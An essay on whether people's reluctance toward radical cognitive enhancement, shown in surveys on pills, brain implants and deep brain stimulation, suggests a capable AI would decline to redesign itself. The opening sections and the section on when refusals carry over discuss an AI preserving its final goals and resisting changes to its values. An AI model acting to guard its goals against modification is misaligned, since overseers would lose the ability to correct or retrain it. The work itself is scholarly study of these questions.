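# Human reluctance toward radical cognitive enhancement as an analogy for AI restraint

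## The argument from human reluctance

Many people say they would refuse a drug, a brain implant, a genetic change or the transfer of their mind to a computer if it might alter who they are or what they care about. Some infer that a capable artificial intelligence (AI) would hesitate in the same way before redesigning itself. If they are right, one step fails in the long-standing argument for an intelligence explosion, a rapid series of AI generations in which each builds a more intelligent one.

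The statistician I. J. Good made that argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, he reasoned, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. Good moved from "could" to "would" without argument, assuming that a machine able to build a better one would do so.

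The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, made the assumption explicit. In outline, his version runs:

1. Machines at least as intelligent as an average human ("AI") will exist before long, absent defeaters.
2. Once they exist, machines more intelligent than the most intelligent human ("AI+") will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, machines as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse ("AI++") will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
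4. AI++ will therefore exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, which is slow by the standards of the writers he was discussing. Human reluctance bears on the qualifier "absent defeaters" at the end of each premise.

### From ability to action

Chalmers supports the third premise with a chain of AIs. AI₁ is the first AI+, AI₀ is its maker, and δ is the difference in intelligence between them. If every AIₙ creates an AIₙ₊₁ that is more intelligent by at least δ, the chain will eventually reach superintelligence. Each link depends on two claims. The first, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, is the substantive claim that a system significantly more intelligent than its maker can also build something significantly more intelligent than anything its maker could build. The second, which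 he calls definitional, is that absent defeaters, a system that can create a more intelligent one will do so.

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from exercising their capacity to create intelligent systems. He also assumes that anyone who can do a thing will do it, given enough motivation and reasonably favourable circumstances. If an AI can build a better one and does not, there are two possible explanations. Its circumstances were unfavourable, such as a war or a shortage of resources, which Chalmers calls a situational defeater, or it lacked the will or had a contrary will, which he calls a motivational defeater. Because both count as exceptions, no case of an able but idle AI could refute the claim. If disinclination did not count as an exception, the step from ability to action would be an ordinary prediction about what AI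 systems will want, and it could be false.

Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher who heard Chalmers present the argument in a talk, complained in a piece for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that the qualification amounts to "absent anything that may get in the way". That would leave the conclusion nearly empty, but the published definition is narrower. If intelligence had a ceiling just above the human level, or if each gain were smaller than the last, one of the premises would be false, and this would not count as a defeater. Thorstad (2022), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, challenges the premises in this way and holds that the argument rests on implausible assumptions about growth. An unwilling AI is a different sort of obstacle, because the explosion would not happen even if every premise were true as Chalmers states it.

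In the fourth section of the paper, Chalmers considers how an intelligence explosion might fail. He is inclined to think the most serious obstacle is that systems will not use the capacities they have, and he writes that "the most likely defeaters are motivational". People may no longer want to build AI as the explosion approaches, or may use law, money or armed force to stop others. (When he raised the possibility of stopping others at the West Point military academy, the consensus was that the US government would not try, since a foreign power would then get there first.) AI+ systems might also be disinclined to create successors, because their designers made them so or because they are intelligent enough to see that successors are not in their interests.

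Chalmers attaches no probability to any of this and says it is far from obvious that there will be any defeaters. He also notes that a single AI+ that greatly values creating greater AI+ might be enough to keep the process going. If that system comes first, the explosion may well be inevitable; if it comes later, other AI+ systems may be able to hold it back. So even a strong tendency to decline may not stop the process. Later, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, his response to 26 commentaries, Chalmers gave more weight to the proportionality thesis. He regretted that no commentator had concentrated on it and suspected that the argument for an explosion largely depends on it.

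Most people who worry about an intelligence explosion do not expect reluctance to play much part. They reason that almost any AI will seek greater intelligence because it helps with almost any goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that "if AIs can improve themselves, they probably will." A recent statement of the argument, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* by the AI governance research institute GovAI, starts from figures for August 2026, when Anthropic reported that AI systems did 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. It mentions diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks as frictions that might slow self-improvement. Both limit what AI systems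 can do, whereas human reluctance is supposed to be evidence about what they might be unwilling to do.

### Enhancement, identity and goals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) defines *enhancement* as biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what health requires. The same technique can be treatment or enhancement, depending on its use. Surgery to strengthen a cyclist's ankle is treatment if the ankle is injured, but enhancement if the ankle is healthy and the aim is a competitive edge. The encyclopedia excludes most electronic and mechanical aids. The comparison with AI requires a broader definition that includes them, so enhancement here means any intervention meant to raise a healthy person's capacities. *Radical enhancement* raises a capacity far beyond the range humans have had, as an implant would if it let its owner recall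 every page of a national library. Some writers also apply the term to transferring a mind to a computer.

People who fear for their identity may mean either of two things. *Numerical identity* is being the same individual before and after a change, and so surviving it. A man who wakes from an operation with a new face is numerically the same man who went under. *Narrative identity* consists of the traits, commitments and history a person uses to describe who they are. A soldier who comes home and says "I am not the person I was" has survived the war but is describing a change in narrative identity.

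*Final goals*, or values, are what an agent wants for its own sake. A miser wants money as a final goal, whereas someone saving for a house wants it as a means. *Value drift* is a change in final goals that the agent did not choose. *Goal preservation* is acting now so that someone will still pursue one's present goals later. For example, a mother might refuse a pill that would leave her perfectly content and indifferent to her children. She might know that she would not regret taking it, but still refuse because of what she wants now.

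Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems have goals and preferences too, and admits that this may be a sort of anthropomorphism. The assumption is hard to avoid, since an AI with nothing resembling a goal could not be reluctant. It requires only that the system consistently act to bring about some outcomes and prevent others, not that it have feelings.

*Self-modification* is an agent's change to its own instructions, weights (the learned numbers that determine a model's responses), tools or hardware. For example, a software agent might rewrite the standing instructions it will receive tomorrow. Koch (2026), in *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?*, distinguishes a system's working rules from the mechanisms that revise those rules and the criteria by which it evaluates revisions. An AI that replaces a slow search routine with a fast one has changed a working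 rule and can still judge the result by its old standards. If it changes the standards themselves, it has no fixed standard for judging whether the change was an improvement, which is much closer to what the mother fears from the pill.

### The analogy in steps

With these terms the inference from people to machines becomes:

1. Many humans decline radical enhancement, or say they would.
2. They decline because it threatens their identity or their values.
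3. A capable AI that could modify itself would face the same threat.
4. So a capable AI would tend to decline.

The first premise is about behaviour, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks because most radical enhancements do not exist. What people say about an imaginary implant may be a poor guide to what they would do about a real one that their colleagues already had. The second premise is about the causes of that behaviour, which a refusal alone does not reveal. Someone who turns down a brain implant may be concerned about its effect on her character or simply about the surgery.

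Writers disagree most about the third. *Deconstructing Superintelligence* (2026) partly supports it, arguing that theories of superintelligence allow a system to alter even the tests for whether it is still the same system, and that few of them explain what would then preserve its identity. By contrast, *Eigenism* (2026), which treats identity as a matter of degree, predicts that a rational AI would welcome upgrades to its capabilities and resist only changes that erase its distinct memories or fundamentally alter its core pattern. If so, only some self-modifications would threaten an AI, and it could become far more capable while avoiding those. A post on AI self-models, *A new paper and microsite about self-models and identity in AIs*, warns more generally that human concepts such as self and identity need careful translation before anyone applies them to AI systems, whose strategic situation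 differs from ours even when their goals are the same. One clear difference is that a developer can copy an AI and run both copies, which is impossible with a human patient.

The word "enhancement" tends to hide another mismatch. Chalmers's chain requires only that each system create a more intelligent one, and this *successor* may be an altered version of the old system or a new one. For humans, creating a new system is closer to having a child or training an apprentice than to taking a drug, and people who would never accept an implant do both. Fear that a separate system will have the wrong goals is a reason not to build it, whereas fear of losing oneself is not. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) bases a case for AI restraint on the fear of wrong goals, without relying on human attitudes to enhancement.

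### When a refusal carries over

A human's refusal of cognitive enhancement is relevant to AI restraint only if the cause of the refusal is also present in the AI. If a patient declines a brain implant because the wound might become infected, her refusal isn't relevant, since an AI doesn't undergo surgery. If she declines because she expects the implant to change her loyalties, her refusal may be relevant, provided the AI has loyalties that a modification could alter.

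People already reason this way about whether AI would seek power. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, finds five speakers arguing that AI has no urge to dominate because the human urge comes from natural selection and AI did not evolve that way. *The Selfish Machine* attributes a version of this argument to Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, who consider it anthropomorphic to think AI would want power, and notes that others find the reassurance false. Whoever is right about dominance, someone who sets aside the human desire for power because AI lacks its evolutionary cause should be equally ready to set aside human aversions with the same kind of origin.

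Even if the test fails, an AI may still decline to improve itself for other reasons. Omohundro (2008) considered building systems that do not want to improve themselves, for instance by giving them a "revulsion" to certain changes. He thought this would be easy in most systems for any specific kind of self-improvement, which leaves open whether a designer could block every kind at once. Such an AI would be reluctant because an engineer made it so, and human refusals would not be evidence for or against its reluctance. Imitation is a harder case because human reluctance would be part of the cause. A language model learns from text in which people often express horror at losing themselves, and it may repeat that sentiment, though further training might remove it.

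Six causes could lie behind a human refusal.

| Cause | A person who declines for this reason | What an AI would need to have |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily risk | fears infection, addiction or brain damage | a working system that a failed change could ruin, with no backup |
| Doubtful benefit | expects little gain, or a gain in one capacity at the expense of another | grounds to think the change would not serve its final goals |
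| Loss of self | fears not surviving, or not recognising the survivor | a stake in its own continuation, or in one account of what it is |
| Change of values | expects to stop caring about what matters now | final goals that the change might alter, and enough foresight to see it |
| Status quo bias | prefers the present state because it is the present state | a learned or built-in pull towards its current state |
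| Moral or social disapproval | thinks the enhancement wrong or unfair, or fears what others will think | a commitment against self-modification, or overseers whose approval affects what it does |

The second premise of the analogy covers only loss of self and change of values. Refusals for other reasons do not support it, however common they are, though some of those reasons may also apply to an AI. Doubtful benefit will surely be one of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia observes that most biomedical enhancements involve trade-offs, such as a longer life with prolonged frailty, and a redesigned AI could likewise gain speed but lose accuracy. But an agent that declines because the benefit is doubtful will accept once the benefit is clear, so this restraint lasts only as long as the doubt.

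The two causes the premise names can also occur separately. A convert may change her values and remain numerically the same person, and a dying man may be content to cease to exist if his children carry on what he cared about. Like the dying man, an AI whose final goals all concern the outside world would have reason to resist a change in its goals but no reason to mind being replaced by a more capable system that shared them.

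## Pills that sharpen attention or change character

Some enhancement drugs already exist, so researchers can compare what people say about enhancement with what they do. Students hoping to study longer or better take Adderall and Ritalin, which are stimulants for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, and modafinil, a drug for excessive sleepiness. None of these drugs is a radical enhancement, but they bear on the analogy's second premise, that people decline enhancement because they fear for their identity or values. A researcher can offer people one imaginary pill for memory and another for kindness, and see whether they treat the two differently.

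### Memory pills and kindness pills

Riis, Simmons and Goodwin (2008), in *Preferences for Enhancement Pharmaceuticals*, ran four studies of young, healthy people and had participants rate how fundamental each of 19 traits was to personal identity. Mind Hacks' *Fearing pharmaceutical modifications* (2008) gives the resulting order. Reflexes were rated least fundamental, followed by rote memory, wakefulness, foreign-language ability, mathematical ability, episodic memory (memory for events in one's own life), concentration and musical ability. Absent-mindedness, self-control and creativity fell in the middle. Then came emotional recovery, relaxation, social comfort, motivation, mood, self-confidence, empathy and, at the top, kindness.

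People were much more reluctant to take a drug for a trait near the top of this list than for one near the bottom. Summarising the results in *Improved Cores Unwanted*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson noted that few wanted more empathy, self-confidence or self-control, while more wanted better rote memory, mathematical ability and wakefulness. Empathy and kindness attracted the least interest of all 19 traits, according to *Moral Enhancement via Direct Emotion Modulation*. Participants most often cited concerns about authenticity, so their refusals fall under "loss of self" (in the narrative sense of "self") in the table of causes above.

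How morally acceptable people found an enhancement strongly predicted whether they wanted it to be legal, but not whether they would take it. When they considered bans, they thought about competition and fairness. A student might therefore want the state to ban a mathematics pill because it is unfair in examinations, yet be willing to take one, or she might let strangers take a kindness pill but refuse it herself. This is good evidence for the second premise because it separates refusal on grounds of identity from refusal on moral grounds.

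A later experiment seems at first to contradict it. Medaglia, Yaden and colleagues (2018), in *Moral attitudes and willingness to induce cognitive enhancement and repair*, used the eight most fundamental ("core") and eight least fundamental ("peripheral") traits from the earlier list but replaced the pill with an imaginary brain stimulator called Ceremode. They registered their predictions in advance. On a scale from 1 to 5, 449 people rated how likely they would be to use Ceremode on themselves, and another 445 answered for other people. Everyone answered about both enhancing healthy brains and repairing injured ones. Averaged across both groups and both uses, people were no less willing to alter core traits than peripheral ones.

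However, the average combines two opposite differences that cancel out. Medaglia and colleagues' estimates imply that people deciding for themselves rated core traits about 0.17 points below peripheral ones, while people deciding for others rated them about 0.18 points above. So people in this experiment were reluctant to alter their own core traits, but only slightly. For comparison, people preferred repair to enhancement by about 0.4 points.

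The study's design may explain some of the difference in size. Medaglia and colleagues told participants that Ceremode was in short supply and asked them to use the whole scale, so the answers show which uses people would prioritize, not which they would refuse. Moral acceptability did predict willingness this time, so the role of moral disapproval remains unsettled. But moral disapproval is unlikely to explain why people were reluctant to change their own core traits, because participants rated changes to core traits as more acceptable than changes to peripheral ones.

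In *Reasons for Comfort and Discomfort with Pharmacological Enhancement*, Cabrera, Fitz and Reiner studied how comfortable people are with someone else's enhancement. Each participant read a story about someone who takes a pill to improve one of twelve cognitive, emotional or social capacities. People were less comfortable the more they thought the pill changed the person's core features, and more comfortable the more they thought it improved the person's success. Both correlations were modest. Identity mattered in all three studies, but it mattered a great deal only in the one by Riis and colleagues.

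### Whether people want a better character

A simpler explanation for turning down a kindness pill is that the person does not especially want to be kinder. In *Do People Want to Be More Moral?*, Sun and Goodwin (2020) asked 800 people to rate their own traits and say how much they wanted to change each one, and put the same questions to 958 people who knew the participants well. Participants wanted to change morally relevant traits, such as honesty, compassion and fairness, less than traits such as anxiety, sociability and productiveness. This held even after Sun and Goodwin allowed for how much of each trait people already had.

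Reynolds (2020) reports in *When deciding how to improve our personalities* that 48% of participants in one group included becoming less anxious among their top three goals, and 44% included becoming less depressed. Only 9% included becoming more compassionate, and 3% becoming more moral in general.

This fits the reluctance to enhance empathy and kindness, but not the rest of the ranking. Mood, relaxation and social comfort also rank high among the traits fundamental to the self, and here people were eager to change them. The answers of friends and relatives also count against a purely identity-based reading. They wanted much the same changes as the participants did, though to a lesser extent, and their own identities were not at stake (though they may have feared losing the person they knew). Reynolds reports self-interest as one likely explanation, since being less depressed obviously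 improves a person's life and being more honest may not.

A follow-up published in 2025, *What's In It for Me?*, compared several explanations in four studies of people in the UK. The results ruled out the ideas that people think moral traits are harder to change, or that they see these traits as causally central, so that altering them would alter much else about a person. The two explanations that remained were that people saw fewer deficiencies in their own moral traits, and that they expected moral improvement to do less for their happiness and goals than other improvements would. Both fall under doubtful benefit in the table above. Doubtful benefit cannot fully explain everyone's reluctance, since a reader who commented on Hanson's post claimed to be well below average in kindness and empathy and did not want more of either.

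The two lines of research can both be right about mood, because people may want a change without wanting it from a pill. A man who longs to be less anxious may take up running and talk to a therapist, yet refuse a drug that would calm him within the hour. The American experiment *Public Attitudes Towards Moral Enhancement* tested this difference for empathy. Its 293 participants read about a 13-year-old bully whose school offers a programme to increase empathy, using a pill in some versions and a video game in others. According to *What drives public attitudes towards moral bioenhancement and why it matters*, people disapproved of the pill but were open to the video game. Both were meant to change the child's character in the same way, so people who objected to the pill cannot have been objecting to the change itself.

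Sun and Goodwin's results therefore support only part of Riis and colleagues' interpretation. People are less inclined to change their moral character than their other traits, but largely because they are satisfied with it and see little to gain.

### Use and effects of the existing drugs

Surveys of actual use give very different figures, mainly because they count different things. *Predictors of Psychoactive and Nootropic Substance Use Among Romanian University Healthcare Students* (2026) found that 362 of 402 respondents used some cognitive enhancer. It attributes part of the variation between surveys to whether they count coffee and dietary supplements. In a 2025 survey, *Investigating cognitive-enhancing supplement use among students at a Dutch life science university*, 11.5% of 287 students had ever taken a cognitive-enhancing supplement.

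In *Prevalence of the use of prescription stimulants as “study drugs”*, Jones and Newton (2024) reviewed surveys of UK students and concluded that use was low overall. Modafinil seemed more common than methylphenidate (Ritalin), and the evidence that use was rising was inconclusive. In the United States, about 4.8 million adults used stimulants non-medically in 2015, more than half of them aged 18 to 25, according to *The Issue of “Smart Drugs” on the Example of Modafinil* (2025). The paper also reports that 2.1% of American adults had misused prescription stimulants, but estimates of stimulant use among people of college age range from 5% to 35%.

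Most people, then, do not take these drugs, but that is not evidence that they are protecting their identities. The drugs target concentration and wakefulness, which are near the bottom of the ranking that Riis and colleagues obtained and so are among the traits people say they would change most readily. Most of the abstention must have another explanation, and an obvious candidate is that the drugs have only modest effects.

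In randomised trials, amphetamines and methylphenidate make healthy volunteers more vigilant and attentive and shorten reaction times, according to the review *Stimulant abuse as a coping strategy*. The effect is larger in people who have slept too little, as it is with caffeine. Gains in memory may come indirectly, from being more awake. *The Use and Impact of Cognitive Enhancers among University Students*, a systematic review, cites an analysis by Smith and Farah that found fairly consistent benefits for learning, especially when recall was delayed. It also cites researchers who consider the evidence in healthy people inconclusive. Ilieva (2012) noted that healthy young people used Adderall widely although laboratory studies of its effectiveness had given variable results. Someone who declines a drug like this may simply have judged correctly that it would do little for her.

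People's willingness to take these drugs also depends on considerations unrelated to personal identity. Sattler, Forlini and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of contextual factors and substance characteristics on perspectives toward cognitive enhancement*, found that strong side effects, regulations and sanctions all put people off. The drugs seemed most tempting to low performers hoping to catch up.

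No study neatly divides refusals into shares for identity, risk and benefit. The closest is *Human Enhancement Technologies* (Immordino, Macis and colleagues, 2026), which covers implants and genetic changes, not pills. The researchers gave 5,556 Americans randomly varied descriptions of a technology and asked whether they would adopt it. About 53% said they would. Severe side effects lowered that figure by about five percentage points, as did describing the technology as enhancing people instead of restoring what they had lost. But about 28% of those who read about health or productivity benefits said they would refuse however large the benefit was. Describing the technology as enhancing people raised this kind of refusal by roughly nine points, while severe side effects raised it by 3.5.

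So a better and safer product would win over many of those who decline, but perhaps a quarter of the population would still refuse. These people cited moral boundaries, human nature and dependence, though most of them did not want to forbid the technology to others. Their answers suggest that people apply a moral limit to their own conduct. Riis and colleagues found the reverse for pills, where people's moral judgements shaped their views on what the law should allow but not their own choices.

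Existing drugs also make it harder to separate ability from character. *The Dark Side of "Smart Drugs"* (2025) cites research by Volkow and colleagues showing that methylphenidate works partly through motivation, by increasing students' interest in monotonous tasks such as mathematical exercises. Students think of it as a concentration drug, and concentration is peripheral in the ranking, while motivation is among the core traits. A student who finds algebra more interesting for an afternoon has accepted a small, temporary change in what she wants to do because she thought the pill would improve an ability. People may guard their character more closely than their abilities without being able to tell which one a given drug will affect.

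### Authenticity and the power of wording

Some critics of enhancement think people are right to be wary. The bioethicist Carl Elliott worried less about improvement as such than about altering "capacities and characteristics fundamental to one's identity". The US President's Council on Bioethics warned in 2003 that people who use biotechnology to become better risk "turning into someone else". The objection is that the resulting person is inauthentic, or that the drug has changed a core trait that should be left alone.

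The philosopher David DeGrazia (2005), in *Enhancement Technologies and Human Identity*, replied that much of this worry trades on the two senses of "identity". He reconstructs the reasoning as follows:

1. The drug alters a person's identity.
2. Altering a person's identity is highly problematic.
3. So the drug is highly problematic.

The first premise is true only of narrative identity, while the second is safe to accept only for numerical identity, since ending one person's existence and replacing her with another would be serious. No enhancement pill does that, because someone whose mind has improved will remember life before the change and keep most of her intentions and attitudes. DeGrazia argues that she therefore survives on any of the main theories of numerical identity, whether they require a continuing mental life or only a living human organism.

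Using the narrative sense throughout avoids the ambiguity, but then the second premise needs a defence. DeGrazia asks what is wrong with changing a person's story about herself if she freely agrees to it. People already revise their stories by training for a marathon or leaving their hometown. On this view, an adult who takes a drug as part of a plan for her own life makes the change herself, using the drug as a means. Some patients reported that they felt fully like themselves only while taking Prozac.

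This argument is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks such drugs are wrong in principle. It is less useful against someone who has thought about it and would still refuse, because her refusal is as much her own choice as the change would have been. It can still distinguish refusals that rest on a mistake from those that rest on valuing one's present character. Someone who turns down a pill because she believes she would cease to exist is mistaken about what pills do, and there is no reason to expect a capable AI to repeat that mistake.

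Even when a trait is fundamental to someone's psychology, their reason to keep it depends on its value. *Moral Enhancement* (2008) imagines a man, Smith, whose emotions get in the way of his acting morally. Losing those emotions might alter a fundamental part of his psychology, but that gives him a reason to keep them only if they have some positive value, and they may have none. If that is right, the defensible part of the concern for identity is close to goal preservation.

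In one experiment, Riis and colleagues varied the advertising tagline for a drug that would enhance a fundamental trait. When the tagline presented the drug as enabling the person's fundamental self instead of enhancing it, interest rose and the preference for enhancing less fundamental traits disappeared. This is the most direct evidence that identity was among people's reasons for reluctance. People are more reluctant to change their character than their abilities, at least when they imagine taking a pill, but the experiment shows that a different tagline can easily remove that difference.

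## Brain implants and the preference for staying as one is

An implant that sharpened a healthy mind would come closer to radical enhancement than any pill now on the market. No company sells one, so the evidence about who would refuse it comes mostly from polls about a hypothetical device. The Pew Research Center (2016) surveyed 4,726 American adults in March of that year for its report *U.S. Public Wary of Biomedical Technologies to 'Enhance' Human Abilities*. Respondents read about a small, surgically implanted computer chip that would give healthy people "a much improved ability to concentrate and process information". In the survey, 66% said they would not want the chip, and 32% said they would.

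Riis and colleagues' participants were fairly willing to take a pill to improve some traits, including concentration. If most people refuse a chip that would improve concentration just as much, much of their objection is probably to the chip rather than the improvement.

Pew asked a similar question in 2021 and published the answers in March 2022 as *AI and Human Enhancement*. This time the chip would let people process information "far more quickly and accurately". Of the 10,260 respondents, 78% did not want it and 20% did. Opposition may have grown in five years, but the two surveys described the chip differently, and the later description may have suggested a larger gain.

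In 2016, approval of brain implants fell as the proposed enhancement became more radical. Pew Research Center asked whether an implant would be an appropriate use of technology or would take technology too far. If it gave people abilities equal to their own natural peak, 47% called it appropriate, compared with 39% for abilities much better than that peak and 30% for abilities far above those of any human to date. The question was about the technology in general, not about what respondents would do themselves.

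More recent polls about brain chips give a similar picture. *Computer chip technology* (Simeon, 2024) reports a YouGov survey in 17 countries and territories, in which 20% of respondents would consider having one. Immordino and colleagues found much more willingness, but their experiment was not limited to implants or enhancement. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 500 American consumers about devices that read the brain from outside the head, and 39% were interested in using one for sleep, focus or mood (EconoTimes, 2026, *Survey Finds 39% Would Use Noninvasive Brain Devices*). This survey is weak evidence because the sample was small and the firm invests in new technology.

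### Reasons for refusing a chip

Surgery is one deterrent. In Pew's later survey, 53% said that brain chips would be more acceptable if they didn't require surgery, while 36% said it would make no difference. In *Neuromodulation perception by the general public*, Atkinson-Clement, Junor and Kaiser (2025) had 784 people rank five ways of altering brain activity. Focused ultrasound, which works from outside the skull, ranked first and implants ranked last. Perceived safety influenced the rankings more than perceived effectiveness.

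People have reason to be cautious about brain implants. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviews reports of neurological and wound complications around the time of surgery, and of devices that changed or deteriorated. The studies are small, some include the same patients, and long-term monitoring is incomplete. Tu concludes that doctors should not treat any design as generally safe.

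All the leading trials are for patients. In November 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gave Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, permission to run a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial whose results can support an application to sell a device, in people with the paralysing disease ALS (Dent, 2026, *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients*). The implant is still experimental, and just over 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's earlier work (Silverman, *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*). Its competitor Paradromics began human trials in 2026 and won permission that October to recruit throughout the United States.

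China is further ahead in bringing a product to market. In March 2026 its regulator approved Neuracle's implant for some people with spinal cord injuries, after tests in a reported 36 patients. Bloomberg's *China approves first brain-computer interface product for commercial use* notes that the device sits outside the brain's outermost membrane and helps patients grasp objects. *China's BCI Tech Steps Out of the Lab* (2026) reports that a Shanghai hospital carried out the first commercial implantation in July. Implants that give healthy people new abilities are still a prospect, according to GAO's *On the Horizon* (2026), a US government review of emerging technologies.

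Permanence worries people about as much as surgery. In 2016, 51% said that an implant with permanent and irreversible effects would be less acceptable. In 2021, 59% said that chips would be more acceptable if people could turn the effects on and off. Pew had asked only whether this switch would make widespread use more acceptable, and a person can say yes to that and still refuse the chip. Vanian (2022), writing in Fortune, nevertheless took the result to mean that six in ten Americans would consider having one. A switch protects people less well against a change of values than against a side effect such as a headache, because someone whose values have changed may no longer want to turn the chip off.

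Inequality troubles many people too, but it is a better reason to oppose the technology than to refuse a chip, because someone who expects to fall behind without one has a selfish reason to accept it. In 2016, 73% expected brain chips to increase inequality because only the wealthy would have them at first. In 2021, 57% thought the chips would widen the gap between people with higher and lower incomes, and 60% thought most people would feel pressure to get one.

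Many respondents also doubted that a chip would do much good. In the later survey, only 24% thought widespread use would improve people's judgement and decisions, and 31% thought it would make them worse. Many participants in Pew Research Center's (2016) focus groups considered implants unnecessary for a healthy person. Yet many people like the idea of greater ability, even if they dislike this way of getting it. *AI and Human Enhancement* also reports that when Pew named no method, 47% were excited by the idea of techniques that would let some people process information far faster.

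The polls contain little about loss of self, and Pew did not ask directly whether people feared becoming someone else. Its closest question was in 2021, when 51% expected widespread use to cause "unwanted changes to the brain" a lot of the time. That could mean a new personality, but it could equally mean memory loss or seizures. In 2016, Pew asked the 37% who found the chip morally unacceptable why they did. They most often answered that it would change God's plan (21%), that it would disrupt nature (19%) and that powerful people might hack or misuse it (17%). However, religious objections do not account for most refusals, since 55% of the least religious respondents did not want the chip either.

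Academic writers give selfhood much more attention. In *Ethical considerations for the use of brain–computer interfaces for cognitive enhancement*, Seth (2024) concludes that such implants raise fundamental questions about who and what people are. The public does make this connection when a treatment targets mood. In a survey described by the hospital group Mass General Brigham, people thought neurotechnology was more likely to change who someone is when it treated mood symptoms than when it treated movement problems. The survey result agrees with the research on pills, in which mood was among the traits people considered fundamental. It also suggests that loss of self is not the main reason for refusing a chip that improves concentration, so Pew's 66% supports the analogy's second premise less than it appears to.

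### Patients who have lived with a change

Some people already have implants that may have changed their personalities. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons place electrodes in the brain and connect them to a pulse generator under the skin, usually in the chest. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and other movement disorders, and sometimes for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder.

*Neurosurgery in Parkinson Disease* (Schüpbach et al., 2006) reports on interviews with 29 patients before and after they received brain implants. Their movement improved, but 19 said they felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves. Other patients welcome the change. *Becoming More Oneself?* (De Haan et al., 2017) reports on interviews with 18 people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, some of whom felt that stimulation had made them more like the person they really were.

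A Dutch case that Leentjens and colleagues published in 2004 shows how much a patient may accept. Stimulation relieved a 62-year-old man's severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic, and his doctors could not find a setting that relieved the disease without causing mania. With the stimulator off, he was calm and competent to decide, but bedridden. The doctors asked him to choose while he was in that state, and he chose to have the stimulator on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

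Researchers disagree about how common personality changes are. Gilbert, Viaña and Ineichen, in *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble*, reviewed more than 1,500 articles and found that ethicists often asserted such changes, although few studies of patients supported them. Estimates also depend on whom researchers ask. In a study by Lewis and colleagues (2015), roughly a fifth of Parkinson's patients noticed a change in their personality after the operation, compared with more than two-fifths of caregivers. Even a real change may have another cause. Parkinson's disease and its drugs can also affect personality, and a patient who can walk again may become more sociable for that reason alone.

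However common the changes are, some people will live with an altered personality if the benefit is large enough. But these patients were escaping a serious illness, so their choices are weak evidence of what a healthy person would give up for a better memory. Asking patients afterwards whether they are content is also problematic. If stimulation has altered someone's values, she answers according to the new ones, and her approval would not reassure the person she was before. The Dutch patient's choice is more informative than most because he made it with the stimulator off.

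### The reversal test

People who refuse a chip may have weighed the reasons carefully, or they may simply prefer things as they are. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a way of telling these apart in *The Reversal Test* (2006). It applies to any quantity that could go up or down, and their main example is human intelligence:

1. Someone believes that raising people's intelligence would have bad consequences overall.
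2. Ask her whether lowering it would also have bad consequences overall.
3. If she says yes, she is committed to thinking that the present level is better than one slightly higher or slightly lower.
4. Ask her to explain why the present level should be the best one.
5. If she cannot, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

The test relies on the thought that it would be a remarkable coincidence if our level of intelligence, of all possible levels, were exactly right. It does not assume that more intelligence is better. Bostrom and Ord accept that there may be good reasons to keep the current level. Evolution might have produced the best level, the change itself might be difficult or risky, or people might have reasons to care about those who exist now that do not extend to improved replacements. They argue that the evolutionary reason is weak for intelligence, because large brains were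 a disadvantage when food was scarce and childbirth was dangerous, and both conditions have changed.

Bostrom and Ord's double reversal test is for people who still think that a change in intelligence in either direction would be bad. In their scenario, a poison has entered the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. Nobody can remove it, but a safe gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage. Most people would agree to use it. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and people will become more intelligent than they ever were unless someone intervenes. Bostrom and Ord think it would be absurd to add fresh poison to the water to prevent this. If the higher level is worth keeping when it arrives this way, there is a strong case that it would have been worth seeking from the start.

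The same reasoning can be applied to an implant. In a 2021 Pew survey, 64% favoured implants to treat age-related mental decline. Suppose one of them, a woman of 75, has a chip that restores her concentration, and doctors then find a cure for the decline itself. With both the chip and the cure, she would concentrate better than she ever had. If she would keep the chip, she does not think that better concentration is bad in itself. The double test can therefore rule out a general objection to greater ability. It does not show that she should have had the chip at 40, because she would still have had to risk the operation, whereas by 75 she has already had it.

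### The experience machine and its reversal

Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is an older thought experiment about whether to exchange one's life for a better one. A person who plugs in floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain and has whatever experiences she chose beforehand, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. While inside, she believes it is all really happening. Nozick thought most people would decline, and he concluded that they care about more than how their lives feel. In his view, they also want to do certain things, be a certain sort of person, and have contact with a reality deeper than one people have made.

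Nozick then imagined a transformation machine, which is much closer to enhancement. It turns people into whatever sort of person they would like to be while they remain themselves. He thought that people who had used it would still refuse the experience machine, so they must care about more than their experiences and characters. In a footnote, he acknowledged that some people would refuse the transformation machine too, because using it seems like cheating. He replied that someone who used it once would still have challenges to overcome.

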